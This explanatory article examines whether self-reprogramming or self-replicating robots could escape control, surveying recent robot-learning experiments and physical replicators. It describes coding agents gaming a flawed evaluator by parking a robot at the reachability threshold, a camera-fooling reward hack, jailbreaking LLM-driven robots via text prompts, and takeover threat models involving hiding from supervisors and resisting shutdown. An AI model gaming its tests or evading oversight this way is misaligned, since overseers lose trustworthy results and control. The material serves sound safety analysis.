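# Can robots that reprogram themselves or build other robots get out of control?

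## What is feared, and what would have to be true for it to happen?

Most factory robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed in advance. Researchers have built robots that learn movements by practice, AI that rewrites a robot's software, and small robots that assemble others like themselves from ready-made parts. This work has revived an old fear that a robot able to change itself or multiply could escape human control. Some people reply that such a robot is a long way off, and that attacks on the robots and AI systems already in use are the nearer danger.

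In the most serious version of the worry, a robot learns from its own trials, so no engineer has written down what it does. It revises its own software and keeps each revision that scores better on some test. It also builds copies, which inherit the revisions and build copies in turn. Small differences arise between the copies, and those that are hard to switch off, or good at getting power and parts, leave more descendants than the rest. After many rounds, the machines behave in ways that no designer chose, and they are too numerous and widespread to recall.

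This scenario requires copying, inherited variation and time, the ingredients of evolution, but not malice or consciousness. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) applied the argument to AI systems in general. It separated "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria of success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the open environment determines which systems reproduce. The philosopher Maarten Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat, but disagreed mainly about how close it is, which he thought the paper had overstated. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answered that the stakes are too high to wait for certainty before acting.

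When robots build copies of themselves, an inherited fault spreads to more machines the longer it goes unnoticed. If one robot builds one copy a month, and every copy does the same, there are two robots after one month, four after two, and 4,096 after a year. A designer who takes eleven months to notice the fault has 2,048 machines to find, and that number doubles with each further month.

In lectures in 1948 and 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out on paper how a machine could build a copy of itself. In *From Idea to Reality*, Taylor and Dorin stress that he wanted such machines to evolve away from the original design, so that offspring could do harder tasks than their parents. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people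 at all such activities could design still better machines. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, traces today's debate about self-improving AI back to that remark. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned of tiny replicators that could reduce the biosphere to dust, a scenario that the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, discusses as the "gray goo problem". Many roboticists find such stories a poor guide. In the World Economic Forum's *Is it dangerous to have robots evolving by themselves?* (2015), Fumiya Iida argued that undue fear could stifle research, and that machines able to design their own successors might find innovations that people would miss.

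### How a robot works, and what changes when it learns

A robot arm on a bench might have the job of pushing pins into holes four millimetres wide. Cameras show the pin and the hole, sensors measure how far each joint has turned, and another reading estimates how hard the gripper is pressing. Many times a second, software called the controller uses these readings to calculate the next command for the motors. The arm's movement changes the readings, and the cycle repeats. Changing how the arm behaves without changing its hardware requires changing the controller.

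An engineer can program a robot arm line by line to put a pin in a hole: move above the hole, descend until the force rises, then shift a millimetre and try again if the pin has not gone in. The arm may still fail, for example if someone moves the hole, but a person who reads the program can work out why. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, points out that industrial safety standards were developed around this sort of machine. If engineers can map the arm's path, they can limit the risk by putting a cage around the arm.

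A policy is a controller learned from data or by trial and error. To train a robot arm by trial and error to put a pin in a hole, an engineer supplies a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a way of scoring attempts. A training procedure then uses the scores to adjust the weights so that successful movements become more likely. This is reinforcement learning, which the survey *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) treats as an important way to acquire complex control policies. The trained arm may work very well, but no line of its policy specifies what to do when the pin slips, so people learn what the policy does mostly by testing it.

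The phrase "outside its programming" is hard to apply to a learned policy, which has no written movements to depart from. But engineers can set everything around the policy: the evaluator, which tests whether a change made the system better, the limits on where the arm may go, and the procedure that adjusts the weights. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, drew the boundary in roughly this place for arms that did the pin task. They let coding agents, AI models that write, run and correct computer code over many steps, rewrite the arms' training code without human help. The limits on movement, the automatic test of success and the routine that resets the bench were set up beforehand under human guidance, and the agents could use them but not alter them. An arm that crossed a limit failed the attempt at once. By this standard, a policy that inserts pins in a way no engineer imagined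 is still inside its programming, unless its high score came from a loosened limit or an altered test.

### Changing itself and copying itself

Self-reprogramming means that a system changes its own controller, weights or harness and keeps the change. The harness is the software around a model or robot that gives it tasks and tools, tests it and records the results. An arm that corrects its grip halfway through an attempt has not reprogrammed itself if it starts the next attempt exactly as before, but it has if it updates its weights from the experience and keeps the update.

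Recursive self-improvement is self-reprogramming that also improves the way later improvements are made. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, explain the difference with a robot that learns to grasp. Updating its policy after failed grasps improves the robot. Suppose that the system also detects that it has too little experience of objects slipping, revises the way it collects practice, and reuses the revised method in later training. Then it has changed the process that produces the improvements. Slightly rearranged, their notation is:

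xₜ₊₁ = U(xₜ, Dₜ; φₜ)

φₜ₊₁ = R(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

Here x is what the robot has learned so far (its policy, predictive models and stored skills), D is the experience available in round t, and φ is the improver, the procedures that choose the practice, score it, update the policy and accept or reject the result. U updates the robot, and R revises the improver. In ordinary robot learning φ stays the same from round to round. The process becomes recursive when a revised φ goes back into the upper equation and governs the next update. The equations don't guarantee that the new φ is better than the old one. To find out, Han and colleagues would give both improvers the same starting robot and the same resources, and see which produces larger gains.

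The AI company Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, uses "recursive self-improvement" more strictly, for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". Under the looser definition, a system that rewrites its own scoring code and then trains the next policy with it already qualifies. A headline announcing recursive self-improvement may therefore be true only in the looser sense.

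Self-replication is a separate ability, and its requirements differ greatly between hardware and software. To replicate its hardware, the pin arm would have to produce another arm, with motors, bearings, cables and chips. Engineers use the word "closure" for the share of a machine's parts, materials, energy and labour that the machine and its copies can supply themselves. A system can replicate its software by copying its weights and the code around them, through an ordinary file transfer, to another computer with enough capacity to run them. Software can also be copied to existing robots, so loading one policy onto a thousand arms of the same model would change the behaviour of all of them at once.

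Being able to reprogram itself doesn't make a robot able to build others, or vice versa. A robot arm could retrain itself every night and never build anything. In Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse*, the roboticist Amira Abdel-Rahman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology describes robots that build copies of themselves but don't reprogram themselves. They look like large inchworms and join premade magnetic pieces into bigger structures or more inchworms. A computer program calculates how many robots the job needs and assigns each one its work, so no person has to direct the copying. The robots themselves carry out programmed steps and have no artificial intelligence.

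### Three meanings of "uncontrolled"

People who warn of "loss of control" mean different things by it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the definitions and found no consensus. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that behaves "contrary to its instruction or programming", which would include many ordinary faults. A consensus statement that AI researchers issued in Singapore covers only cases with no clear path to regaining control. In defence, the term can mean an adversary gaining control of a weapon, and in the car industry it can mean a skid.

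"Uncontrolled" can describe three different events for the pin arm. One is a malfunction, such as when a joint sensor sticks, the controller calculates from a false reading, and the arm swings into the bench. The movement serves no goal, and replacing the sensor fixes the problem.

Another fear is that a robot will pursue a goal nobody intended, which researchers call misalignment. If the test of success relies on a single camera, a policy could earn full marks by holding the pin where it merely looks, from that angle, as if it is in the hole. Training would then reinforce the trick as readily as the real skill. Xiao and colleagues used two camera views to prevent false positives of this sort in a related task, threading a zip tie. A technician would find nothing broken in such an arm, because the fault is in the test. Science News Explores retells a well-known extreme case, a thought experiment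 in which an immensely capable robot told only to make paperclips turns the whole planet into paperclips and paperclip-making machines.

The remaining meaning of "out of control" is hijacking, in which an outsider takes command of a robot or AI system that otherwise works. The intruder may exploit a flaw in the robot's software. Many newer robots have a further weakness because they plan their actions with the same kind of AI model that runs chatbots. Barez and his colleagues got a range of such robots to do hazardous things using only text prompts.

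Stix and colleagues also grade these events by severity and by persistence, or how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They use "deviation" for an event that causes some harm but is easy to contain, and "loss of control" for one that is difficult or impossible to contain. Most robot accidents are deviations, since someone presses the stop button. The fear of runaway robots is mainly about persistence. It usually assumes misalignment, but Stix and colleagues note that a malfunction alone could also cause a loss of control if the system already had enough access and resources when it failed.

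### The conditions

For the fear to come true in its strong form, four things have to hold of the same system at the same time:

- It can change the software that governs it, make working copies of itself, or both.
- It can go on doing so without people supplying parts, power, computers or approval.
- The changes or the copying lead away from what its designers intended.
- People do not notice in time, or they notice and cannot stop it.

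Existing machines can meet one of these conditions and fall well short of another. Abdel-Rahman's inchworms make more inchworms, but only from pieces that someone has manufactured. Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, told Science News Explores that runaway replication is not an issue while robots need people to build their parts. If people make a hundred sets of parts a month, there can be at most a hundred new robots a month, so the number of robots can't keep doubling. Lipson thinks that later machines could overcome this limit. The need for human approval is a much weaker barrier than the need for parts, because people can choose to give it up, as an operator does by letting updates install overnight without review.

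Departing from the intended behaviour is a separate condition from changing, because change is often harmless. A robot arm that retrains itself every night and gets a little better at inserting pins is doing what its makers hoped for. Engineers use the word drift when behaviour gradually moves away from what was intended over many updates or copies. Even when each robot works correctly, the robots can make more copies than anyone wanted.

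People can stop a single robot arm on a bench by unplugging it. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026), an AI system that people could not switch off would have to plan and act alone over long periods, hide what it was doing from its supervisors, get into systems that matter in the physical world, and withstand attempts to turn it off. The article said AI still fell well short in these abilities, but it also pointed to recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

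The four conditions are probably not independent, so multiplying their separate odds would probably give the wrong chance of all four being met. If they were independent and each had an even chance, all four would be met one time in sixteen. Müller and colleagues argue that an AI system able to deceive people gains leverage over them, which could bring it further abilities, including replication. On that view, meeting one condition makes the others more likely. The odds also differ between robots and the software that runs them, because software needs no motors, and a computer to hold it is far easier to get than a factory.

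A hijacked robot needs few of these conditions. It does not have to change itself or make copies, its owner keeps supplying power and spare parts, and its controller can work exactly as designed while obeying the wrong person. People must still fail to notice and stop it in time, and someone who means harm must have a way in, which a runaway machine does not require. This supports the view of experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, who worry more about criminals using AI agents than about AI running wild. An intruder who commands one robot can do only what that robot can do, unless the attack includes a worm, malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself. A worm makes self-copying possible without any robot having to build another.

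## Can robots reprogram themselves?

Robots in laboratories can reprogram themselves, if a coding agent running on a computer next to the robot counts as part of it. By late 2026, several research groups had built systems in which coding agents rewrote a robot's controller, tried the new version and kept it if it did better. Some of these systems ran for hours and one ran for weeks, and no person wrote any robot code. People still chose the tasks, supervised how the tests were made and stepped in when a system got stuck. A robot that got out of control by reprogramming itself would have to keep doing so without that help, so how much help these systems need matters as much as how well they perform.

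### The loop, step by step

The arm that puts pins into holes tries the task a few dozen times while its cameras and joint sensors record what happens, and the evaluator judges each attempt a success or a failure. The coding agent then reads the logs, looks at video frames and guesses what caused the failures, for example that the arm pushes down before the pin is over the hole. Based on that guess, it changes a line in a hand-written program, a setting in the training procedure, or the examples from which the policy learns. The arm tests the changed version, and the system keeps it only if it does better than the old one. The next round starts from whichever version the system kept.

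Coding agents already routinely write, test and revise ordinary software, where each step is quick and easy. It is simple to check whether a program has sorted a list, a failed test usually points to the fault, and running the test again takes a fraction of a second. When a robot arm practises a task such as inserting a pin, someone has to put the pin back after each attempt. A near miss may look like a success on camera, and a program that worked in the morning may fail in the afternoon because the friction has changed. Judging attempts and resetting the bench therefore account for more of the difficulty than writing code does.

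### Eight benches that practised unattended

Xiao and colleagues first automated the judging and resetting. Their system, ENPIRE (June 2026), consists of eight identical benches, each with two robot arms, cameras, a workstation and its own coding agent. The robots worked on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block onto a target (Push-T), putting pins into a pin box, seating a computer chip in its socket, and cutting the tail off a zip tie.

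At the start, people recorded a few minutes of successful and failed attempts for each automatic test and specified how accurate and fast the test had to be. A coding agent then wrote the test. Agents also wrote the routine that returns the bench to its starting state, and they revised their work as people assessed it. The finished test for the pins checked whether the tip lined up with the hole, how far down the arm had gone, and how much force it met. From then on, the agents could not change this set-up or the limits on movement.

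Everything else was open to the agents. They ran commands without asking for approval and had unrestricted internet access. For the pins, they were told to reach 50 successes in a row. They read research papers, rewrote the training code and shared results through Git, a tool that programmers use to merge one another's work, so an agent at one bench could copy an idea that had worked at another. In one run on the pins they tried more than seventy ideas, and a few accounted for most of the progress. One of these, which kept the policy close to demonstrated movements while it learned by trial and error, added 10.8 percentage points to the success rate. Late refinements added about one point each. Nobody stood by to stop a bad movement, so the designers capped the force of the grippers to make an arm that misses the hole stall instead of pushing until something breaks.

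The main result is a 99% success rate on Push-T, the pins and the zip tie, where success means completing the task within eight retries. An arm with only a 44% chance on each try would also succeed 99% of the time if the tries were independent (1 − 0.56⁸ ≈ 0.99). Xiao and colleagues defend the measure on the grounds that the tries are not independent, because the arm has to recover from whatever state its last failure left behind, as a robot in real use would. That is a fair reason to count recoveries, but the figure does not mean the arm has a 99% chance of succeeding on its first try.

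Eight robots learned a little more than twice as fast as one. Push-T took one robot about five hours to master and eight robots about two. The time for the pins fell from more than an hour and a half to about forty minutes. As the fleet grew, each robot spent less of its time moving, because its agent spent longer reading what the other agents had done. The agents' computing use also grew faster than the number of robots. With this way of sharing work, a growing fleet of self-improving robots would not speed up in proportion to its size.

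The real benches were also much harder than the simulated ones. Xiao and colleagues asked three commercial coding agents to solve Push-T only by writing control programs, without training a neural network. All three solved the task in simulation, but two failed on the real hardware. A simulator's physics is consistent, so an agent can tell whether a small change helped. This is harder to tell on a real table, where friction and the arm's response vary from one attempt to the next.

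### 123 rounds in a simulated kitchen

ENPIRE's tasks are short. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) gave coding agents a longer household chore of about fifteen steps and let them work on it for 123 rounds, which took several weeks of continuous running. The simulated robot had to take mustard and mayonnaise from a kitchen counter and put them on the top shelf of the fridge, after moving anything already there.

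The agents could change almost all of the robot's software: the program that listed the steps, the skills it called (find an object, approach it, grasp it), and the outside AI models that the skills used, for example to outline objects in a picture. Only people could change the harness, which included the evaluator, the memory of past attempts and the description of the robot's motors. People were not allowed to write skills. Each proposed change to a skill had to fix a recorded failure when the system replayed it, then beat the old version on fresh scenes and on a task the agents had never seen.

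The early rounds went well. The condiments started outside the robot's view, but nobody had told the agents this, and the robot kept pointing confidently at similar-looking objects. At first the agents tried to rank those objects better. Then Wang corrected the evaluator so that it reported that no camera could see the target. The agents requested a model for choosing where to look, found that it treated the robot's own starting position as an obstacle, had the bug repaired, and wrapped the model in a new skill. By round 16 the robot looked around when it couldn't see its target, a behaviour no person had written.

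The robot never completed the fridge task. In each of the last twenty rounds, it failed to find the top shelf in three of the four test scenes and failed at the grasp in the fourth. It also never completed a second task, putting an item in a cabinet. It succeeded only on a third task, putting an item in the sink, and most of those successes were accidents in which the gripper opened in the wrong place and the item fell in.

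The shelf problem shows that a capable agent can do a lot of work without solving a task. The robot's image models could find shelves but could not tell which was the top one. The agents could not change what those models recognized, so they wrote code that tried to define "the top shelf" by geometry. The skill grew to about three thousand lines with 33 adjustable thresholds, and it kept failing when the viewpoint changed. When Wang asked a freely available model trained on both pictures and text to find the top shelf, it identified the right one in all four recorded views. The coding agents were also models of this kind and had seen pictures of every failure, but they could affect the robot only by writing code, and their code did not capture what they could see in the pictures.

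Wang derives from this record three conditions that an improvement has to meet. The agent must be told the real cause of the failure. A fix must exist among the things the agent can change. And the test must distinguish a better version from a worse one in the situations where the change matters. The search skill met all three once Wang had corrected the evaluator. The top shelf failed the second condition. Grasping failed the first, because the arm sometimes stopped short of an object and the evaluator reported only that the gripper had made no contact, so the agents tried to improve the grip.

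Long chores add a difficulty of their own, which Wang expresses as a product. If a task has m steps, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances that each step succeeds once the earlier ones have, then the chance S of completing the whole task is

S = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

Suppose that a robot succeeds at each of fifteen steps 95% of the time. It completes the task only 46% of the time, since 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46. If an agent then works on the first step until it succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds 48% of the time, a gain that would be hard to detect in a few dozen trials. To finish the task nine times in ten, the robot would need every step to succeed about 99.3% of the time. In general, if the chance of success at step j rises by Δpⱼ, the whole task gains

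ΔS = (p₁ × … × pⱼ₋₁) × Δpⱼ × (pⱼ₊₁ × … × pₘ)

The first bracket is the chance that the robot reaches the improved step, and the last is the chance that it completes every step after it.

The first bracket also limits learning. More than half of the attempts at the fridge task failed at the first step, and almost none got beyond the fourth. The agents therefore had plenty of evidence about finding things but very little about placing them, and nearly all the changes that passed the tests were to perception. In round 118 they found a better grasp, which won repeated comparisons on unseen scenes, but the next five rounds produced no completed tasks.

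The agents also exploited the evaluator's mistakes, though they did not intend to cheat. For much of the run, the evaluator counted an object as reachable if it lay within a certain distance of the arm's base. The approach skill came to park the robot right at that distance, and hundreds of its recorded successes were within a millimetre of the limit. The grasps that followed could not reach the object. This was a small case of misalignment, because the skill passed the test without serving its purpose. A stronger agent would probably have found this flaw sooner.

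Keeping the system's results reliable took 113 human repairs to the harness, about two for every change that the agents got accepted. Some repairs followed complaints from the agents, which often identified a real bug in the harness when they explained why they had declined to change a skill. Wang concludes that the agents were rarely the bottleneck. This is plausible, since raising their reasoning effort made no visible difference, but the experiment can't prove it. It was a single run in one simulated kitchen, with no comparison run, and Wang changed the AI models and the harness along the way. Wang says that a different agent might have solved the task.

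The contrast with ENPIRE fits Wang's account. ENPIRE's reset routine puts the arm right at the start of the hard part of a task, with the pin already over the hole, so every attempt tests the step that needs work. Wang similarly recommends starting tests of long chores just before the step that has changed. In both experiments, people first had to build something that could judge the robot correctly. This would take much more work for a household, with its thousands of objects and vague instructions, than for a box of pins.

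### A language model programs a robot dog

An AI model can also program a robot it has never used before, without many rounds of practice. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an Anthropic test with an off-the-shelf four-legged robot. In August 2025, two teams of Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, had tried to get the robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The version of Claude available then, working alone, got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

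In the second phase, published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 worked by itself. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction, approved the model's commands and let it move on from one task to the next. Both human teams had completed four of the tasks, which took the team without Claude 361 minutes and the team with Claude 181 minutes. The model alone took an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds over three trials. It wrote about a thousand lines of code, much of which worked the first time, while the team with Claude had written more than ten thousand.

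Claude still did not fetch the ball. It could write a program that detected the ball and walked the robot around behind it, but the program could not push the ball back, which requires constantly tracking where the ball has moved and adjusting the next push. The human teams had also failed to program this, though people could do it by hand with a controller after some practice. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked. The test also left out the hardest layer of robot software, which turns "walk forward" into commands for each motor, because the manufacturer had already supplied it.

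Project Fetch is evidence of a skill that self-reprogramming needs, not an example of it. Claude wrote software for a robot, but it did not repeatedly test and revise that software against a score, and a person approved what it ran. Work that took non-experts an afternoon now takes minutes, and in ten months the model went from failing at the first step to failing only at the last.

### Improving the robot and improving the improver

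A robot can get better in every round without getting better at improving, and it is getting better at improving that could lead to runaway improvement. In the survey *Who Improves the Robot?* (October 2026), Zhou, Yang and colleagues separate the two with a scale from L0 to L5. They ask whether a system changes only the software that the robot uses to do tasks or also the improver that produces those changes, and whether the gain shows up only on the task the robot practised or on other tasks as well.

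| Level | What the system changes and keeps without human help | Where the gain appears |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, or nothing without people intervening | Not applicable |
| L1 | The software the robot uses for tasks | The task it practised |
| L2 | That software and the improver | The task it practised |
| L3 | The software the robot uses for tasks | Other tasks |
| L4 | That software and the improver | Other tasks |
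| L5 | The same as L4 | Other tasks, with independent proof that each new improver works better than the last |

Zhou and colleagues define a task by the sequence of skills it needs. Picking up a cup from a table and picking it up from the top of a cabinet count as the same task, because both consist of a grasp. Taking the cup out of a closed cabinet is a different task, because the robot has to open the door first. By this definition, five of the seven evaluations they examined closely did not establish a gain beyond the practised task, including ENPIRE's pin experiment.

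L5 requires "recursive gain." The test is essentially the comparison that Han and colleagues propose, in which the old and new improvers start from the same robot with the same resources. Neither improver can be able to read or modify the evaluator, and the gain has to hold across tasks. Zhou and colleagues found no system with recursive gain in the literature they surveyed. They also found no benchmark for measuring it in robots, so the result reflects missing tests as well as missing abilities. Running the comparison on real hardware requires many trials with each version, which is slow and wears out the machines.

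Two other systems have "recursive" in their full titles, so they are a good check on that finding. *RoboEvo²* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned policy with a coding agent. The policy attempts a set of tasks, and the agent studies each failure and looks for a correction in three ways at once: with code alone, with code guided by a recorded demonstration, and with code that hands the delicate part of the task to the policy. The system keeps the smoothest correction that works. It stores useful programs in a library with notes on what the agent tried, and it uses the recorded movements to train the policy to prefer the correction to the original mistake. The agent then uses the improved policy in its next search. A new version replaces the old one only if its success rate is higher.

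On a simulated benchmark called LIBERO-PRO, the policy working alone went from 11.0% success to 84.1% in eight rounds, and the cost of running the coding agent fell from about $431 a round to $99. Each round added between 0.4 and 21.1 percentage points. Gains have to shrink as a score nears 100%, so a fairer measure is the share of the remaining failures that each round removed. That share did not rise steadily over the eight rounds, which removed 24%, 16%, 17%, 28%, 31%, 2%, 26% and 7%. On a second benchmark, RoboTwin, the share rose for four rounds, from 10% to 32%, and then fell to 7% in the fifth.

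Any acceleration over those four rounds doesn't show that the improver got better, because each round began with a better robot, which may be easier to improve even if the improver stays the same. Another experiment in the paper comes closer to the required test. Liu and colleagues trained the policy both with a library of programs that could grow and with a frozen one. The version with the growing library was ahead by 9.8 points after one round, 14.3 after two and 18.7 after three. This is good evidence that the system's own products made its later learning more productive. It isn't recursive gain as Zhou and colleagues define it, because after the first round the two versions were no longer improving the same robot, and because the comparison stayed within a single benchmark. The only part of the improver that changed was the agent's store of programs and notes on earlier repairs, while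 the three search methods, the training procedure and the rule for accepting changes stayed the same.

Liu and colleagues also tested their system on a real two-armed robot, the Unitree G1-D, trying four tasks ten times each. A policy trained on 120 demonstrations that the system had collected for itself succeeded in 34 of 40 trials, against 32 for one trained on 200 demonstrations by people. A difference of two trials in forty is too small to show which is better, but the system matched the human teaching without anyone steering the arms. An operator still had to put the robot and the objects back in place after failures. Software improved in this way can also work on other types of robot. In simulation, a library developed on one type of robot succeeded 45.8% of the time on that type, and 41.0% and 42.5% on two others, with changes only to the control interface.

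In *Embodied Turing Machines*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned policy with a shared library of ordinary code written by coding agents. The code measures where objects are and decides what the arms should do, and no AI model runs while the robot works. On a simulated benchmark of 42 two-armed tasks, the library succeeded 70.24% of the time, compared with 31.38% for the best earlier entry.

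Hu and colleagues' improvements accumulated, while Wang's mostly did not. The agents accepted a change only if it raised the success rate on its intended task by more than the normal variation between runs. New options in the shared code stayed off unless a program turned them on, which protected the tasks that already worked. While debugging, the agents could also compare the robot's measurements with the true positions in the simulator, which made it easier to trace a failure to its cause. However, the method requires the exact camera positions and the shapes and sizes of the objects, which the benchmark publishes. On a real robot someone would have to measure them, and Hu and colleagues have not tried that yet.

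They argue that the process is recursive because each addition to the library makes the next task easier, so that the robot's abilities "grow exponentially". The curve they show for this is a sketch and isn't based on measurements. They did measure that 83% of the code used by new tasks came from the library, and that agents reached an average success rate of 47% within 15 hours on tasks that started with no program. To show that the library speeds up learning, they would have to start the same agents on the same tasks with a small library and with a large one, and compare the results after equal time. The improver itself did not change, because people designed the loop and fixed its rules, so the system is at most L3 on Zhou and colleagues' scale.

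Both papers use "recursive" for a loop in which each round starts from the result of the last. Neither contradicts the survey, although RoboEvo²'s frozen-library experiment suggests that a proper test might find recursive gain. Recursive gain matters mainly because, without it, there is little reason to expect robots to improve at an ever-faster rate, as Good's argument about machines designing better machines would require. A robot at L1 can still do something its makers didn't want if its evaluator is wrong, as Wang's parking robot did. AI systems that improve other AI models face fewer physical obstacles and are a separate case.

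In *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques*, Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) examined 77 systems from papers published up to July 2026. They looked for robots whose software revises its own code after a failure, remembers what worked from one task to the next, and tries out competing versions to select the best. Only a few very recent systems, including ENPIRE, did all three. The skills that people can buy are much simpler. The robot maker Unitree runs an online store where owners can download movements for their robots, but each is a fixed recording that the robot plays back. Jena and colleagues found no skill on sale that adapts on the robot itself, for example by adjusting its grip to each piece of fruit to avoid bruising it.

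## Can a robot build a copy of itself?

Robots could multiply without people only by building other robots, not by rewriting their own software. Since the early 2000s, several laboratories have had robots build other robots on a small scale. The robots joined ready-made parts into new robots identical or nearly identical to themselves, but none made a motor, a battery or a chip. In the most recent experiment, published in October 2026, a person steered the parent robot to every part it picked up.

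### A plan that the machine both follows and copies

Self-copying can look logically impossible. Suppose a machine carries a plan of itself and builds whatever the plan describes. The plan is part of the machine, so a complete plan would have to contain a copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. If the plan leaves itself out, the new machine has no plan and can't build anything.

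Von Neumann's solution was to use one plan in two ways. His machine has four parts:

- a constructor, A, which reads a description and builds whatever it describes
- a copier, B, which duplicates a description without acting on it
- a controller, C, which switches on the constructor and the copier in turn
- a tape that holds a description of A, B and C

The controller first starts the constructor, which follows the tape and builds a new A, B and C. This new machine has no tape yet. The controller then starts the copier, which duplicates the tape mark by mark, and puts the duplicate into the new machine. If d(X) stands for the description of a machine X, the whole process is

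(A + B + C) + d(A + B + C) → two machines, each (A + B + C) + d(A + B + C)

The tape describes only A, B and C, not itself, which avoids an endless series of plans. The copier can duplicate the tape without a description of it, just as a photocopier can duplicate a recipe without instructions for that recipe.

Living cells work in much the same way, although von Neumann gave his lectures before anyone knew the structure of DNA. *Building a community to engineer synthetic cells and organelles from the bottom-up* sets out the same two requirements for making a cell from scratch. The cell needs machinery that reads the genetic instructions and builds a new cell from them, and a module that copies the instructions and puts the copy into the daughter cell.

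Von Neumann assumed a ready supply of parts. He pictured the machine in a stockroom with eight kinds of part, four for logic and four for structure and movement. He found this hard to analyse exactly, so he moved to an imaginary grid of squares, each in one of 29 states that change according to the neighbouring squares. In 1995 Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first full implementation, with slightly different rules. The machine's body takes up 6,329 squares and its tape 145,315. It needs about 63 billion steps to make a copy, which would have taken two years on a computer running a thousand steps a second.

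When Suthakorn and Chirikjian reviewed the field in *Toward Self-Replication of Robot Control Circuitry by Self-Inspection*, nobody had built this constructor as a robot. They worked on another way to avoid the problem of the endless plan, in which the robot inspects itself to get the information that von Neumann had put on the tape.

### Cubes on a powered table

Some early physical replicators were very simple. One consisted of wooden tiles that tumbled into a new arrangement when shoved. Freitas and Merkle describe a more capable one, a small tracked robot, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). It followed painted lines across a surface of two metres by three and joined four subsystems to build a copy of itself: a controller, a left tread, a right tread, and a gripper with sensors. The experimenters had put each subsystem at a known position, and magnets and shaped blocks helped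 the pieces line up.

A better-known demonstration came from Hod Lipson's laboratory, then at Cornell University. In *Self-reproducing machines*, Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams (2005) described robots that they and Lipson had made from identical plastic cubes about ten centimetres wide. Each cube has two halves that swivel along a diagonal, so a tower of cubes can bend over. Weiss reported in Science News that each cube contains a motor, a microprocessor, electromagnets and the complete program for replication.

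To copy itself, a robot tower of four cubes bends over and sets its top cube on the table. The remaining three cubes pick up new ones from two feeding points and add them to the first. A tower can't reach over another of the same height, so the half-built copy helps by standing itself up. The process took about two and a half minutes, and nobody steered it. But people had to keep putting new cubes at the feeding points, and the robots drew their power from contacts in the table. The copy consists of the same cubes with the same program, so it could in principle repeat the process if people gave it a powered table and more cubes.

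These robots don't need von Neumann's copier, because people have already loaded the program into the new cubes. If a tower rewrote its own program, its offspring would still start with the version that people had loaded, unless the robots could also send software to each other. This matters because people who fear runaway robots assume that copies inherit any changes their parent has made to itself.

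Lipson and Bryant Adams, a mathematician at Cornell, argued that replication is a matter of degree and depends on the surroundings. Rabbits replicate well in a forest, poorly in a desert and abysmally in deep space, as they put it in *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005). By this standard the cubes replicate well on their table and not at all on the floor next to it. Their replication even depends partly on the exact position of the feeding points. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took up that problem in the same year, asking how a machine can replicate properly if its components turn up at random (*Machines making other machines*, 2005).

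### Simpler parts

A robot that assembles a copy from two complicated halves has done much less than one that assembles it from hundreds of screws, wires and gears. Lee and Chirikjian (2007), in *Robotic self-replication*, proposed a way to measure this difference. Their measure takes into account the number of active elements in each subsystem, the number of connections between subsystems, how evenly the complexity is spread, and how complex the whole robot is compared with its parts.

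Suppose a robot has 60 active elements. If it comes in six parts with ten elements each, the parent has to assemble six equally simple parts. If one part contains 55 elements and the other five contain one each, people did nearly all the work when they built the big part, and the parent only adds the remaining five elements.

Lee and Chirikjian's prototype assembled six subsystems into an exact functional replica of itself in partly structured surroundings. People had made the subsystems, but these were simple compared with a self-contained module such as Lipson's cube. The two researchers took this as a hint that machines could one day copy themselves from many very basic components without help. Later groups mostly put more into each module, which makes assembly easier but leaves more of the robot for people to build.

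### Swimming clumps of frog cells

Living cells are the most complicated ready-made parts anyone has used. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues took stem cells from early frog embryos and kept them in a mild salt solution. The cells stick together in balls of about 3,000, grow tiny beating hairs, and begin to swim. These balls are known as xenobots, after the frog *Xenopus laevis*.

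The researchers put twelve xenobots in a dish six centimetres wide with about 60,000 loose cells. As the xenobots swam, they happened to push loose cells into piles, and a pile of at least fifty cells could develop into a new swimming ball over about five days. The researchers then moved the offspring to a fresh dish with more loose cells. No new balls formed in dishes that had loose cells but no xenobots, so the parents' movement was producing them.

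The copying stopped after one generation in four of five trials and after two in the fifth. Each generation had fewer and smaller members than the last, until the offspring were too small to swim. The team then looked for a better shape for the parents using an evolutionary algorithm, a program that varies designs, tests them in simulation and keeps the best. The result was a C shape, which the team sculpted by hand. In three trials with C-shaped parents, the copying lasted three generations on average and four in the best trial.

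But the C-shaped parents had round offspring. A researcher had used tools to give the parents their better shape, and they had no way of passing it on, so improvements like this can't accumulate over generations.

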